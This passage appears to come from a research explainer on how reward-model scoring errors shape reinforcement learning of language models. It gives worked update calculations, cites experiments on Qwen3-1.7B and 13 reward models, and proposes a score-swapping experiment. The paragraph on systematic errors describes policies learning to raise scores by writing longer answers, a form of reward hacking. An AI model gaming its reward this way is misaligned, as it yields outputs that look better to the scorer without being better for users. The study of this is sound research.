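Under the same update rule, wrong scores have little effect if the policy is very unlikely to write the answers concerned, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. This supports the sceptics, but the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on, because it requires the answers' initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time.

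A near miss that the policy writes often can hold back training even if the reward model ranks it correctly. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 1% of the time, a near miss 20% of the time and a bad answer otherwise, with scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.62. The update for the right answer is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and for the near miss it is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. Training therefore favours the near miss at first, and the policy can keep writing it for a very long time. If the near miss scored −1 instead, its update would be slightly negative and the right answer would gain. For this reason, Shang and colleagues count some errors as beneficial, including scoring a mediocre answer too low.

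They found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two conditions. One reward gave the policy half a point for each condition it met, and the other gave points only for meeting both. When one condition was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that condition, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. There were exceptions, and both rewards usually worked when the conditions were about equally easy.

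Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They compared how well ordinary accuracy and an adjusted version predicted the training results. The adjusted version ignores an error if every wrong answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but all the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently improve the predictions. For these models and prompts, then, improbable test answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted training results so poorly.

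### When errors on hard pairs should matter most

Scoring errors should do the most damage when a policy often writes both the right answer and a near miss. In a choice between two answers, the update is p × (1 − p) × the score gap, where p is the probability of the right answer. For a gap of 1, the update is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Errors on hard pairs should also matter more as a policy improves, because more comparisons are then between good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that training results depend on how accurately the best answers are scored.

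Systematic errors should do more harm than random ones. If a reward model reverses a score gap in a random 25% of prompts, the average gap is half as large but still favours the right answer, so the policy learns more slowly. If it reverses the gap whenever the near miss is longer, the policy can learn to write longer near misses. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7B reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72B model.

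An experiment could isolate the effect of these errors by changing only the ranking of near misses. Researchers would need requests with conditions that a program can check, and a policy that meets them about half the time. For each prompt, the policy would write a group of answers and a reward model would score them. In the baseline run, the program would rearrange the scores so that every answer that met the conditions ranked above every near miss. In other runs, the researchers would swap the scores of a right answer and a near miss in 10%, 25% or 40% of the prompts, choosing the prompts at random in some runs and favouring those with a longer near miss in others.

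Swapping scores leaves a group's average and variance unchanged, so neither could explain a difference in the results. To measure the effect of noise alone, a control run would swap scores with equally large gaps between answers that both met the conditions. The researchers would repeat each run several times and count near misses on new requests, both after reinforcement learning and in best-of-16 sampling from the original policy.
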